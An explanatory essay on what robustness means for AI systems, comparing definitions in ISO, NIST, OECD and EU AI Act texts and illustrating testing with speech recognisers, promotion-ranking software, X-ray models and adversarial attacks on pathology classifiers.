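# What robustness means in different industries and uses of AI, and how each decides whether a system is robust

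## What a claim of robustness says

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working well enough when conditions change. Software engineers take their definition from the 1990 glossary of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, which describes robustness as the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) adapts that definition to systems that learn from data. Laws, standards and company policies now call for robustness in artificial intelligence (AI) wherever errors have serious consequences, but specialists do not agree on what it is. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a review that summarised 380 papers, calls the notion ill-defined.

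The IEEE definition suits programs that have a specification. In a payroll program, a letter in the salary field is an invalid input, and the correct response is an error message. A program that learned its behaviour from examples usually has no such rule, and it makes mistakes even under ordinary conditions. ISO/IEC 25059, the quality standard for AI systems from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023), treats a certain error rate as normal. For these programs, "correctly" in the definition has to become "well enough", and somebody has to set that threshold.

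ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical tests of robustness, gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for German as people speak it in Germany (ISO, 2025). A system's domain of use is the set of inputs and conditions its developers designed it for. For this system, the domain includes speech with distant voices in the background, recordings from a poor microphone and corrupted audio files. It excludes Austrian German, which has its own words and pronunciation. The developer can still test the system on Austrian speakers without committing to serve them, and users can learn from the results what to expect if they try it with Austrian German. ISO closed the vote on this draft on 28 April 2026, and the wording may change before publication.

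Nobody can say whether the recogniser is robust without knowing four things: what has to stay stable (the target), which changes the system has to withstand and how large they may be (the perturbation range), how much the target may degrade (the tolerance), and where the domain of use ends. ISO's general definition, under which a robust system maintains its performance "under any circumstances", specifies none of them.

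### How a recogniser learns, and how testers score it

Developers start with recordings and a correct transcript, or label, for each. A training algorithm adjusts the model, a mathematical function from sound to text, until its output closely matches the transcripts. This match proves little by itself, because a sufficiently flexible model can fit accidental features of those recordings and then do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore hold back some recordings as a test set. As Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, the test score is trustworthy only if nobody has looked at the test set while choosing the model. Strictly, a test set can be used only once, so many teams keep a third portion, the validation data, for tuning.

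Zhang and colleagues write the quantity that testers are after as

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], with x drawn from D.

Here h(x) is the model's answer, c(x) is the right answer, and D is the distribution of future inputs, meaning which inputs will come in and how often. Accuracy on a test set estimates E(h) only for the D that the test set represents.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It can make a system look better than it is when one answer is rare. Suppose a call centre uses software to flag emergencies in its call transcripts. Of 1,000 calls, 50 are emergencies. The software flags 60 calls, 40 of which are emergencies. It is right about 970 calls, an accuracy of 97%, but software that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 95%. Precision is the share of flagged calls that are emergencies (40 of 60, or 67%). Recall is the share of emergencies that the software flags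 (40 of 50, or 80%).

Software of this kind usually gives each call a score and flags calls that score above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off increases recall but generally reduces precision. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary call. An AUROC of 1 means that the score separates the two classes perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

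The same change can affect these measures differently. If emergencies fall from 50 to 5 in every 1,000 calls and the software treats each type of call exactly as before, recall stays at 80% and AUROC does not change. But precision falls from 67% to 16%, because the software now raises about 21 false alarms for every 4 emergencies it catches. If a noisy line instead lowers every score by the same amount, AUROC again does not change, but software with a fixed cut-off may miss emergencies that it used to catch.

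The usual measure for transcripts is word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 114 test scenarios for speech recognisers, measures robustness by subtracting the error rate on clean speech from the error rate under a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues do the equivalent with correctness, subtracting performance under perturbed conditions from performance under normal ones. They call the result r, for robustness, but a larger r means a less robust system, so "performance drop" is the clearer name.

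### Filling in the four parts

Word error rate, the obvious target for the recogniser, counts every difference from the reference transcript as an error, even one that no reader would mind. This matters for Swiss German because a recogniser usually has to turn the dialect into Standard German, and several renderings may be equally good. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports a raw word error rate of 25.6% for one such system, and 13.8% on a measure that separates errors of content from differences of style. The second measure is the paper's own, so the exact gap deserves some caution. But if the limit were 20%, the system would fail on raw word error rate and pass on the second measure.

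Whether a system counts as robust also depends on what the user wants from the output. In *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?*, Dolev, Lutz and Aepli (2024) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on Swiss German, using automatic scores, a close reading of examples and a survey of 28 people. They judged it viable as long as the desired output is Standard German. That judgement would not hold for a linguist who needs a word-for-word transcript of the dialect.

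A robustness target does not have to be an average. ISO's draft uses "stability" to mean that a system's output stays the same under a perturbation. This is stricter than steady accuracy, because noise that adds errors to twenty sentences and corrects twenty others changes forty outputs but can leave the error rate the same. The draft also counts organisational measures, such as handing control to an operator, as ways to achieve robustness. A speech recogniser that transcribes Austrian German badly, but reliably detects it and transfers the caller to a person, could then still meet its target, because the target would be a safe state rather than a good transcript.

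The perturbation range must state both the kinds of perturbation and their sizes. Engineers state the size of noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB the two are equal. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) describes tests with random noise at 20, 10, 5 and 0 dB, and reports results at 10 dB, where the noise has little effect on overall word error rate. This is decent support for a claim about random noise at 10 dB, but not for a claim about noise at 0 dB or about the distant voices in ISO's example, which contain words that a recogniser might transcribe.

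"Austrian German" is an even looser label, since a variety of a language combines several changes. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) measures the effects of such changes separately, using a large version of Whisper on recordings of German dialects. The model got 86% of the words right where dialect and Standard German agree, and 75% where they differ in pronunciation or word form. Where the dialect uses a different word, it made an error 63% of the time. Dialect can differ from the standard much more than an Austrian newsreader's speech does, so these figures are a poor guide to how often an Austrian caller would meet an error. But they suggest that a recogniser can handle an accent fairly well and still fail on vocabulary, which a single score for "dialect" would hide.

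A claim of robustness also needs a tolerance, which limits how much worse performance can get. If the word error rate goes from 8% in a quiet room to 11% in a noisy one, it rises by three percentage points, or 38% in relative terms, and the tolerance has to specify which figure it limits. It also has to reflect the consequences of an error. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) gives several speech recognisers' transcripts of a Bavarian speaker asking to see all reminders. The large Whisper model got one word wrong and returned, roughly, "beget me all reminders", while the smallest returned near-nonsense. A voice assistant might well open the right list from the large model's transcript, but a court reporter could not file it. ISO's draft requires developers to set the threshold before the assessment and lets them choose the number.

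Developers also choose the domain of use, and a narrower domain makes a robustness claim easier to meet but less useful to whoever relies on it. *Using Kaldi for Automatic Speech Recognition of Conversational Austrian German* (2023) describes a recogniser for Austrian speakers, so Austrian pronunciation is a normal condition rather than a perturbation. For read speech, the researchers got their lowest error rate with a standard pronunciation dictionary, changed only by reducing its set of sounds to fit Austrian usage. For conversation, they removed stretches with laughter, singing, incomprehensible words or a speaker touching the microphone. This is defensible in an experiment, but the resulting error rates apply only to conversations without those things.

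A tester can disprove a claim that has all four parts. For example, the claim might be that for adults from Germany dictating in an office, background voices at least 10 dB quieter than the speaker add no more than three percentage points to the word error rate. A claim about Austrian callers would be separate, with its own range and tolerance. Grote and colleagues report that two philosophers, Freiesleben and Grote, define robustness itself as relative in a similar way.

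### Shifts, accidents and attacks

A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a system and the data it processes in use. It can occur without any new kinds of input. ISO's draft gives the example of a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women but used by a population that is 80% male. Suppose, for illustration, that it gets 10% of men's words wrong and 6% of women's. Its overall error rate rises from 8% to 9.2%, although it processes each voice as it did before. The draft discusses this case under robustness outside the domain, but describes robustness to distribution shift in its clause on robustness inside the domain. Anyone who applies the draft would therefore do well to describe the shift itself rather than rely on the label.

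Noise, accents and changes in who calls are accidental perturbations, whereas an attacker chooses a perturbation to cause an error. Shah and colleagues include both types in their scenarios. To simulate noise, they mix in recordings of real environments at set levels. To simulate an attack, they use the model's internals to compute a small change to the sound that would make the transcript less accurate, apply it, and repeat, keeping the alteration within a loudness limit. In a second version of the attack, they look for one sound that causes transcription errors in many recordings. An attacker could insert that sound somewhere along the line without knowing what the next caller will say.

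Adversarial robustness is robustness to inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a system fail. Random noise of a given loudness is just one of an enormous number of possible sounds, most of which may be harmless, while an attacker searches those sounds for a harmful one. A speech recogniser's score in a noisy café is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under attack, even if the noise is equally loud in both cases.

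### Neighbouring terms

Accuracy is the easiest related property to distinguish from robustness. A speech recogniser that gets half of all words wrong in both quiet and noisy rooms has no performance drop, but it is too inaccurate to be worth buying. A robustness goal therefore needs a minimum for performance in normal conditions as well as a limit on the drop.

Generalisation, in its basic sense, is good performance on examples that the model did not see in training. A recogniser that handles new, quiet recordings from Germany as well as its training recordings generalises, but it may or may not tolerate noise. Tocchetti and colleagues found that some authors also apply the word to performance under distribution shift and even under attack, which makes it nearly a synonym for robustness.

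Security covers more than altered inputs. Model stealing, an example given by Zhang and colleagues, breaches a system's security but doesn't make its transcripts any worse. Safety concerns harm. A process that uses a fragile recogniser can be safe if a nurse checks each dictated dose before anyone acts on it, and a very robust recogniser can accurately transcribe a dangerous order.

Engineers mostly use "resilience" to mean recovery after something has gone wrong. If a corrupted file crashes the recogniser and it is running again two seconds later, it is resilient but not robust to corrupted files. Writers don't always keep the two terms distinct. Zhang and colleagues, for example, explain robustness as the "resilience" of a system's correctness under perturbation.

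Reliability causes the most confusion. A draft from BIS, the Indian standards body, defines it as confidence that a system will run without failures for a specified period. If no Austrian ever called, a speech recogniser could work for a year without a failure. It would be reliable in that service, but its robustness to Austrian German would be unknown. ISO/IEC 25059 nevertheless makes robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability. The draft of the second edition, which CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* reproduces for Europe, keeps it there, next to faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability, and gives security and safety their own headings. The 2023 edition also lists generalisation, resilience and reliability among the conditions under which a robust system has to keep its level of correctness, so it classes robustness as part of reliability while also using reliability to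 define robustness.

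## The view that one general definition can serve every AI system

Legislators and standards bodies that write rules for all of AI need a word that applies to both a tumour detector and a tool for ranking job applicants. Since 2019 they have mostly chosen "robust". They accept that the tests will differ between uses, but hold that the definition, and the procedure for turning it into a test, can be the same everywhere.

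### Five wordings

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, under which trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The panel included "robust" because a system can do harm by accident even when its makers mean well, according to AI Standards Hub's summary of the guidelines. PANELFIT, a European project that wrote guidance on data protection, lists the guidelines' four parts of technical robustness as resilience to attack and security; a fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility. The guidelines therefore treat reliability as part of robustness, while ISO/IEC 25059 does the reverse.

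The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, followed a month later with its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It states that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe so that they "function appropriately" in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in "other adverse conditions". The word "appropriately" lets a system do less in bad conditions than in good ones, provided it poses no unreasonable risk. In its commentary, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, the OECD explains robustness as the ability to "withstand or overcome adverse conditions", including digital security risks.

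The strictest wording comes from a technical report by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). TR 24029-1, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), requires a robust system to perform as well as usual "under any circumstances". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses almost the same sentence in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. But in the framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the system has to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances".

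Both phrases come from ISO/IEC, since NIST took its definition from a 2022 ISO/IEC vocabulary, but they set very different tests. If a system has to perform under any circumstances, one condition in which its performance falls is enough to show that it isn't robust. "A variety" doesn't specify which conditions or how many, so a vendor who had tried three kinds of background noise could claim to meet it. NIST makes up for this by adding a requirement missing from ISO/IEC's sentence, that a robust system should also minimise harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting.

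### What Article 15 requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the only law among the five texts. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Act sets out ethical principles for AI and makes some of them binding for high-risk systems, which include many uses in healthcare, education, employment and law enforcement. The Act does not define robustness. Article 15 contains the main duties, and the European Commission's *Article 15* gives them in the official numbering.

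Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. Under Article 15(2), the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 15(3) requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put their name to it, to declare levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, but it doesn't mention robustness or cybersecurity. Article 13, on transparency, requires providers to tell users what level of robustness they tested for.

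Article 15(4) contains most of the content on robustness. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from contact with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, which may include redundancy such as backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later learning. A hiring tool that learns from the careers of people it selected would be an example, because it has no data on how the rejected applicants would have done.

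Article 15(5) covers attackers who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance. It puts adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake, under cybersecurity, whereas the expert group had put resilience to attack under robustness. For a speech recogniser, street noise would therefore fall under 15(4) and a sound that an attacker computed would fall under 15(5), although both might cause the same wrong word.

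"Appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" are different yardsticks. Suppose the best known methods still leave a tumour detector unreliable on images from old scanners. It may be as resilient as possible and yet not appropriate for a hospital that owns old scanners. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) object that the article sets objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptable limits. (They cite the resilience duty as 15.3, which is 15(4) in the official text.)

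### Why use one definition

Without a common definition, a buyer cannot tell what a seller means by "robust". Tamponi and colleagues found that researchers in computer vision alone have used "robustness" for plain accuracy on held-out images, accuracy in new settings, tolerance of blur and noise, and resistance to attack. A hospital might be offered two "robust" products, one of which has passed only an ordinary accuracy test. With a shared definition, the hospital and its regulator can put the same questions to both sellers, though the answers may not settle which product is better. This matters most to buyers without engineers of their own.

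A general rule also covers uses for which no sector body has written rules. Long before the AI Act, carmakers had ISO 26262, a safety standard that calls for specific steps in designing and testing vehicle software. A company that sells software for ranking employees for promotion has no comparable standard. If only sector rules existed, the company would have no duty to make its software robust until somebody wrote a rule for promotion software, and the same would be true of each new use. This is a strong argument because it holds even if sector rules are better where they exist.

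Neutrality between technologies works in a similar way. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which covers both a small decision tree and a large language model. If a law required robustness only of neural networks, a provider could avoid the requirement by switching to another technique without reducing the risk to the public.

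Finally, a general duty may last longer than a specific one. The OECD wanted a standard flexible enough to "stand the test of time", and it has had to revise the text twice, in 2023 and 2024, as generative AI spread. The 2024 revision added, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, but the OECD's list of changes includes no new account of robustness. By then the principles had 47 adherents, including the EU (OECD, 2024). A phrase like "as resilient as possible" can also become more demanding as methods improve, without a new vote in parliament, while Tamponi and colleagues warn that a benchmark can be obsolete within months. The OECD's record is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a sentence that rules out very little rarely needs changing. The record supports keeping test details out of legislation,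 but it doesn't show that general wording is enough to test a system.

### From a goal to a decision

Besides its definition, TR 24029-1 contains a six-step procedure for checking whether a system is robust. The report gives background and imposes no requirements, and the European standards bodies adopted it in December 2023 as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), included the same steps in a non-binding guide to the AI Act and worked through them for software that ranks employees for promotion. AESIA gives no test results, so the figures below are invented.

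The developer first states the robustness goals and chooses metrics for judging whether the system has met them. AESIA's design team sets a threshold for each of four properties: reliability, stability, sensitivity and relevance. Stability and sensitivity concern how far the ranking may move when the input changes. Relevance concerns which inputs drive the ranking, so that a person can check whether they are the right ones. AESIA also treats missing information as a risk, because the software collects data from several sources and could rank an employee with an incomplete file too low.

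Suppose the company has 1,000 employees, and a panel has studied all of them closely and chosen 100 for promotion. With complete files, the top 100 names on the software's list include 60 of the panel's choices. A random selection of 100 employees would include about 10, so the list does six times better than chance, a ratio analysts call the lift. The team might aim to keep the lift at 5.5 or more, and the drop in AUROC to no more than 0.05, when a fifth of the entries in the files are missing.

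Next the developer plans the tests. ISO/IEC expects a written protocol that covers the rationale, data, extreme cases, analysis and record-keeping. AESIA's team decides that no formal method (a mathematical proof) suits its software, so it combines statistical and empirical methods. It prepares a separate dataset for each property and keeps these datasets out of training. In the third step, it runs the tests and stores the results with the model version that produced them.

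The fourth step is to analyse the outcome with the metrics from the first step. In the invented example, deleting a fifth of the entries reduces the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88, which is within the limit. But only 52 of the panel's choices are still in the top 100, so the lift is 5.2, which is below the goal.

Interpreting the results is a separate step because chance affects them. With only 100 promoted employees in the test, chance alone could move the count of 52 by about 10 in either direction. The software may have missed the goal, or it may be good enough to meet the goal and have fallen short in this test by chance. To reduce that margin to about two percentage points, the team would need about 2,000 promoted employees, more than the whole company has. It could pool data from several companies, but then it would be testing on workplaces unlike the one that will use the software.

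The last step is to decide whether the system has achieved the test objective. If it has not, the developer returns to an earlier step and may, in ISO/IEC's examples, add goals, modify or add metrics, look at further aspects or plan new tests. This is sensible when the test was poor, but a team whose software failed on lift could also drop that metric and pass on AUROC without improving the software.

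Repeating the test also gives weak software more chances to pass by luck. If software that is slightly too weak has a one-in-five chance of passing any one test, five fresh tests give it about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once. AESIA's recommendation to repeat the cycle until the system reaches the goal creates this risk. ISO/IEC offers a partial safeguard in its first step, which allows the relevant stakeholders to approve the decision criteria. For example, if a works council had approved the limit on lift, the developer would have to explain why it wanted to remove the limit. A final test on data not used in earlier rounds would address the luck that comes from repeated testing.

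### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

ISO/IEC sorts the methods for the second step into three families. Statistical methods apply mathematical measures to a specified set of data, as in the test of lift above. Anyone with the same software and data can reproduce the result and calculate how much confidence to place in it. These methods are the most common, and their main limit is the data. A test with randomly deleted entries is weak evidence of how a system will perform on files in which the gaps cluster among people who have recently changed department.

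AESIA's second example is a statistical test of a different system, which sorts complaints into true and false. The developer selects equal numbers of each, changes 5% of the words in every complaint at random, and checks whether the system's label changes. According to the guide, labelling a true complaint false is an especially serious error, because nobody may then act on it. The same workflow has produced a different target and perturbation for this system, as supporters of a general definition would expect.

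Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set. The second part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), describes the usual approach. An engineer writes the system as a mathematical model, states the requirement as a formula, and runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. The requirement might be that a photo of a car still gets the label "car" after any rotation of up to five degrees. This is a local property, because a proof for one photo does not cover other photos. A global property holds for all valid inputs, so the engineer first has to define which inputs are valid. That is feasible where each input has its own meaning, as in a system for avoiding collisions between aircraft, and much harder where each input is a single pixel. Formal methods also have trouble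 with large systems.

Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. ISO/IEC's report lists field trials, tests in which people assess the outputs afterwards, and benchmarking. In a field trial, a limited group of users tries the new system in its intended situations. For the promotion software, managers in one department could make their decisions as usual, compare them with the list, and discuss the differences with people who know the staff. They might notice that the software marks down employees who returned from parental leave, which no one had thought to test. Because such assessments are partly subjective, a second group of managers might reach a different conclusion. ISO/IEC therefore considers it usually necessary to combine empirical and statistical methods.

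### Performance under any circumstances

No useful system can satisfy a literal reading of ISO/IEC's definition. If every entry in the employees' files were deleted, for example, the promotion software could rank the employees no better than chance.

ISO/IEC gives further evidence for this objection in the same report, where it warns that systems based on deep neural networks (networks with many layers) have "built-in malfunctions" that adversarial examples expose, and that known remedies are only partly effective. Taken literally, the definition therefore excludes systems that the report explains how to assess. Tamponi and colleagues add that the target, the perturbations and the tolerance, which the definition leaves open, all depend on where and how people will use the system.

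A defender of the general definition can answer that nobody applies it without the first step of the workflow, setting a robustness goal. ISO/IEC describes that goal as the answer to the question "To what degree is the system required to be robust?", which would be pointless if every system had to be perfectly robust. According to a note to the definition, the report deals mainly with changes in input data, but the wording is broader so as not to exclude hardware failure and other circumstances. On this reading, "any" means that a developer may not dismiss a whole kind of circumstance as irrelevant by definition, not that the system has to withstand all of them. In the second part of the series, ISO/IEC goes further and calls robustness "inseparable from the domain" in which a network operates.

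This reply successfully defends the definition, but if the goal carries the perturbation range, the tolerance and the pass mark, the definition no longer helps anyone decide whether a given system passes. One vendor of promotion software could set a goal for files with 5% of their entries missing and another for files with 30% missing, and both could call their products robust. The general texts don't supply the number either, since NIST leaves precise thresholds to human judgement and ISO's draft third part leaves them to the developer. The benefit to buyers described earlier therefore depends on whether vendors publish their goals. A shared definition makes the two products easy to compare if they do, but if vendors publish only the word "robust", it makes products that meet different goals look alike.

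A narrower goal also leaves out whatever the developer failed to foresee, which the policy texts specifically address. NIST's account of robustness includes uses that nobody initially anticipated. Recital 75 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, says high-risk systems should withstand "unexpected situations", among other things. No developer can promise full performance in a situation nobody has thought of, but the recital suggests a more modest target, a mechanism that lets the system stop safely when it meets certain anomalies or leaves the boundaries its developer has set.

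A robustness goal can include both steady performance inside the declared range and a safe response outside it. AESIA proposes something close to this for the promotion software. The system lists every employee about whom it has less information than average and alerts staff, who can fill the gaps. The developer needs to predict that files can be incomplete but not why, which AESIA considers hard to do because the possible causes are so varied. An error that left a file complete but wrong, such as swapping two employees' records, would not trigger an alert.

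## The view that robustness must be defined for each use

Whether the promotion software passes depends on the robustness goal its developer has set, and very little on the general definition. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that a claim of robustness has no definite meaning until it specifies what has to stay stable and under which changes. On this view, "the system is robust" is as incomplete as "Vienna is further east".

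*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) gives the fullest account of this view. It starts with four failures that seem to have little in common. A model for diagnosing pneumonia relied on hooks at the edges of the X-rays. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease could not grade many photographs from clinics in Thailand because the lighting was poor. A coloured patch in a street scene disabled part of the vision system of self-driving cars. In a lending example, a model that was fair at first starts to charge disadvantaged groups more because better-off applicants have learned to game it. Engineers would say all four systems lack robustness, and Freiesleben and Grote ask what that means.

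### A target, a modifier, a range and a tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote treat robustness as a relation between a target, which has to stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. In everyday speech, by contrast, people call a single thing robust, such as a coffee machine that generally works. Almost any step in building and using a model can be the target or the modifier, as long as the modifier comes before the target. For example, the training data can be the modifier and the model's predictions the target, but not the reverse, because changing the predictions cannot affect the data that produced them.

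Robustness is a causal relation. Suppose a COVID-19 model does worse at a hospital with an old X-ray machine than at one with a new machine. The machine may be the reason, or the first hospital's patients may be harder to diagnose. A claim that the model is robust to the machine is about what would happen if someone changed only the machine, and it can be true even if nobody ever does.

Freiesleben and Grote call the perturbation range the modifier's domain, which is different from the domain of use. They also allow for a tolerance, which should be lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

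Their Definition 1 combines these parts. A target is robust to a modifier if no relevant intervention within the range changes the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, T is robust to M if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

T is the target, M the modifier, D the perturbation range and α the tolerance. The expression do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to m rather than observing that value. The developer also has to choose the function d, which measures how far the target has moved. Here are the five slots for two very different systems, with invented figures.

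| Slot | COVID-19 X-ray model | Loan software that advises rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Target | AUROC in use | The advice on what would get the loan approved |
| Modifier | The images that the model receives | The model behind the advice |
| Range | Images from four named X-ray machines | The next two yearly retrainings |
| Distance | Fall in AUROC from the usual machine | Share of advice that no longer leads to a loan |
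| Tolerance | 0.03 | 5% |

Suppose the X-ray model has an AUROC of 0.90 on the usual machine, 0.89 and 0.88 on two others, and 0.82 on a portable one. It is not robust in this range, even if only one image in a hundred comes from the portable machine, because the definition requires stability for every m. The loan software fails if retraining invalidates 8% of its advice, even if the retrained model predicts defaults better. An applicant who has spent a year raising her income by the recommended amount would care more about whether the advice still holds than about the model's accuracy. Applicants who follow the advice also change the data the model later receives, which can make the advice invalid.

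If the formula is read literally, a model whose AUROC rose by 0.05 on a better machine would also fail, because a distance doesn't show whether performance rose or fell. The table avoids this by counting only falls.

### Is there one thing to define?

Freiesleben and Grote consider three explanations of why researchers use the word "robustness" in so many ways. They accept one of these, that people have different purposes. A carmaker has to worry about attacks on its cameras, while an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus has more reason to worry that people will change their behaviour in response to the forecast. This explanation is compatible with a single concept that has many applications. The other two are sceptical, because they imply that a theory of robustness is impossible or unnecessary.

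One sceptic holds, with good reason, that "robustness" is a vague label for unrelated phenomena. An attacker searches for the most harmful input, whereas images from a new X-ray machine differ without anyone intending harm. The remedies differ as well. Developers may remove misleading marks from X-rays, retrain a model as the population changes, or attack their own model during training so that it learns to resist. Freiesleben and Grote themselves report that defences against attack tend to work only for certain attacks. If two attacks on the same model can need different defences, a word that also covers new machines and unstable loan advice may be too broad to help developers choose a remedy.

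They reply that Definition 1 fits all these cases. For an attack, the range contains the small alterations that an attacker could make. For a loan model that applicants game, it contains the populations that the model's decisions would produce. This refutes the claim that the cases have no shared structure, but the definition is so general that it also fits a coffee machine. A sceptic can still make the weaker claim that the cases share a form but not causes or remedies, which only experiments could refute.

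*A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) offers another structure that fits, in which the user specifies how likely each perturbation is, how to score stability and how much each input counts. It defines robustness independently of accuracy. A classifier that answered "no COVID" to every X-ray would get the highest possible score, because no perturbation could change its answer. Freiesleben and Grote say that a system must perform well on ordinary data to be robust, but their Definition 1 doesn't include that condition. The same classifier would meet Definition 1, because its AUROC is 0.5 on every machine.

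Tibo and colleagues combine the two properties into a lower bound on accuracy under a perturbation. If a classifier is right on a share α of ordinary inputs, and the perturbation changes the correct answer for at most a share ε and the classifier's answer for a share δ, then accuracy under the perturbation is at least α − ε − δ. If those shares are 92%, 1% and 4%, the bound is 87%. The two frameworks therefore differ mainly in whether they include accuracy in the definition of robustness or treat it as a separate property.

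The other sceptic thinks robustness is real but already has other names. On this view, calling the COVID-19 model robust to a new X-ray machine just means that it generalises from one machine's images to another's. Statisticians also use "extrapolation" for prediction beyond the range of the training data, and "uncertainty" for how far a result might vary. If these terms cover everything "robustness" does, regulators could use them in their requirements instead.

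Extrapolation is the easiest to rule out as a definition of robustness, because it assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Robustness can also mean handling changes in that relation. Dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020, but were less common with the variants of late 2022. A model that diagnoses from symptoms has to handle that change even if each patient's symptoms resemble ones it has seen before.

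Generalisation in its basic sense does not involve change, but "out-of-distribution generalisation" does, which makes it harder to distinguish from robustness. Freiesleben and Grote give three reasons for preferring their own term. They object that nobody has specified which distributions the model must generalise to or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. This is a weak reason, because someone could add those conditions, and the result would be very close to Definition 1 with performance as the target. They add that their concept is causal and so helps developers improve a model as well as test it, but researchers could also study generalisation causally. Their strongest reason is that generalisation concerns only performance, so it does not cover other properties, such as the stability of loan advice.

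Freiesleben and Grote point out that uncertainty weights each scenario by its probability, while robustness treats every scenario in the range equally. In the X-ray example, the portable machine supplies only 1% of the images, so a drop of 0.08 on that machine hardly affects the expected result, but it is enough for the model to no longer count as robust. This contrast depends on which scenarios the developer includes in the range. If the range contains whole hospitals' mixtures of images rather than single machines, the portable machine's 1% share is already part of the mixture, and the model may pass.

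The second sceptic is wrong about robustness as a whole, because the concept covers targets that the other terms miss. But the sceptic is nearly right about performance in use, which Freiesleben and Grote regard as the most important target. For that target, a carefully specified claim of out-of-distribution generalisation would serve equally well in place of a claim of robustness.

### From the use to the test

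A provider who has to comply with the AI Act needs help filling the slots. Tamponi and colleagues reduce them to two questions, "robustness of what" (the target) and "robustness to what" (the perturbation range). Their account is narrower than Freiesleben and Grote's because the target is always performance, so it would not cover the loan advice.

Which measure of performance must be robust depends on which errors do the most harm. A filter that selects videos for children should prioritize precision, because showing a harmful video is worse than excluding some harmless ones. A system that looks for shoplifters may prioritize recall if the shop can tolerate false alarms.

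According to Tamponi and colleagues, what a system must be robust to depends on the use case, the data and the model. The use case consists of the field, the task and the environment. Software that reads CT scans, for instance, may have to cope with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses. The type of data determines what a perturbation can look like, such as blur in an image or a typing error in a text. If developers use poor data to train a model to resist attacks, the model may look more robust than it is when testers use only weak attacks. Different model designs also have different weaknesses. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, has improved accuracy but made some models easier to attack.

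The model is an odd item on this list because patients need the same protection whichever design the developer chose. Testers should use the design to decide where to look for weaknesses, but the goal should stay the same.

Tamponi and colleagues illustrate their argument with two image classifiers, both convolutional neural networks, a long-established design for images. One, from *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022), sorts microscope slides of kidney cancer into three subtypes. Its developers trained it on slides from 897 patients in a public cancer archive and tested it on slides from 249 patients from Aachen, where it reached an AUROC of 0.960.

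They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, which builds up a harmful change in small steps, as Shah and colleagues' attack on speech recognisers did. The AUROC fell to 0.919 at low strength, 0.749 at medium strength and 0.429 at high strength, which is worse than chance. The high strength was 0.0015 on the researchers' scale. In a blinded test, people noticed the changes only at about 0.19, so a pathologist would have seen nothing wrong with the slides.

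The researchers also tried six attacks on the same 450 image tiles. At high strength, the five attacks that share a strength scale succeeded on 24% to 50% of the tiles. AdvDrop, which has its own scale, succeeded on 56% at its highest setting. Training on attacked images raised the AUROC under a strong projected gradient descent attack from 0.429 to 0.932, and lowered the AUROC on clean slides only from 0.960 to 0.954. The researchers caution that this defence requires precise knowledge of the attack in advance.

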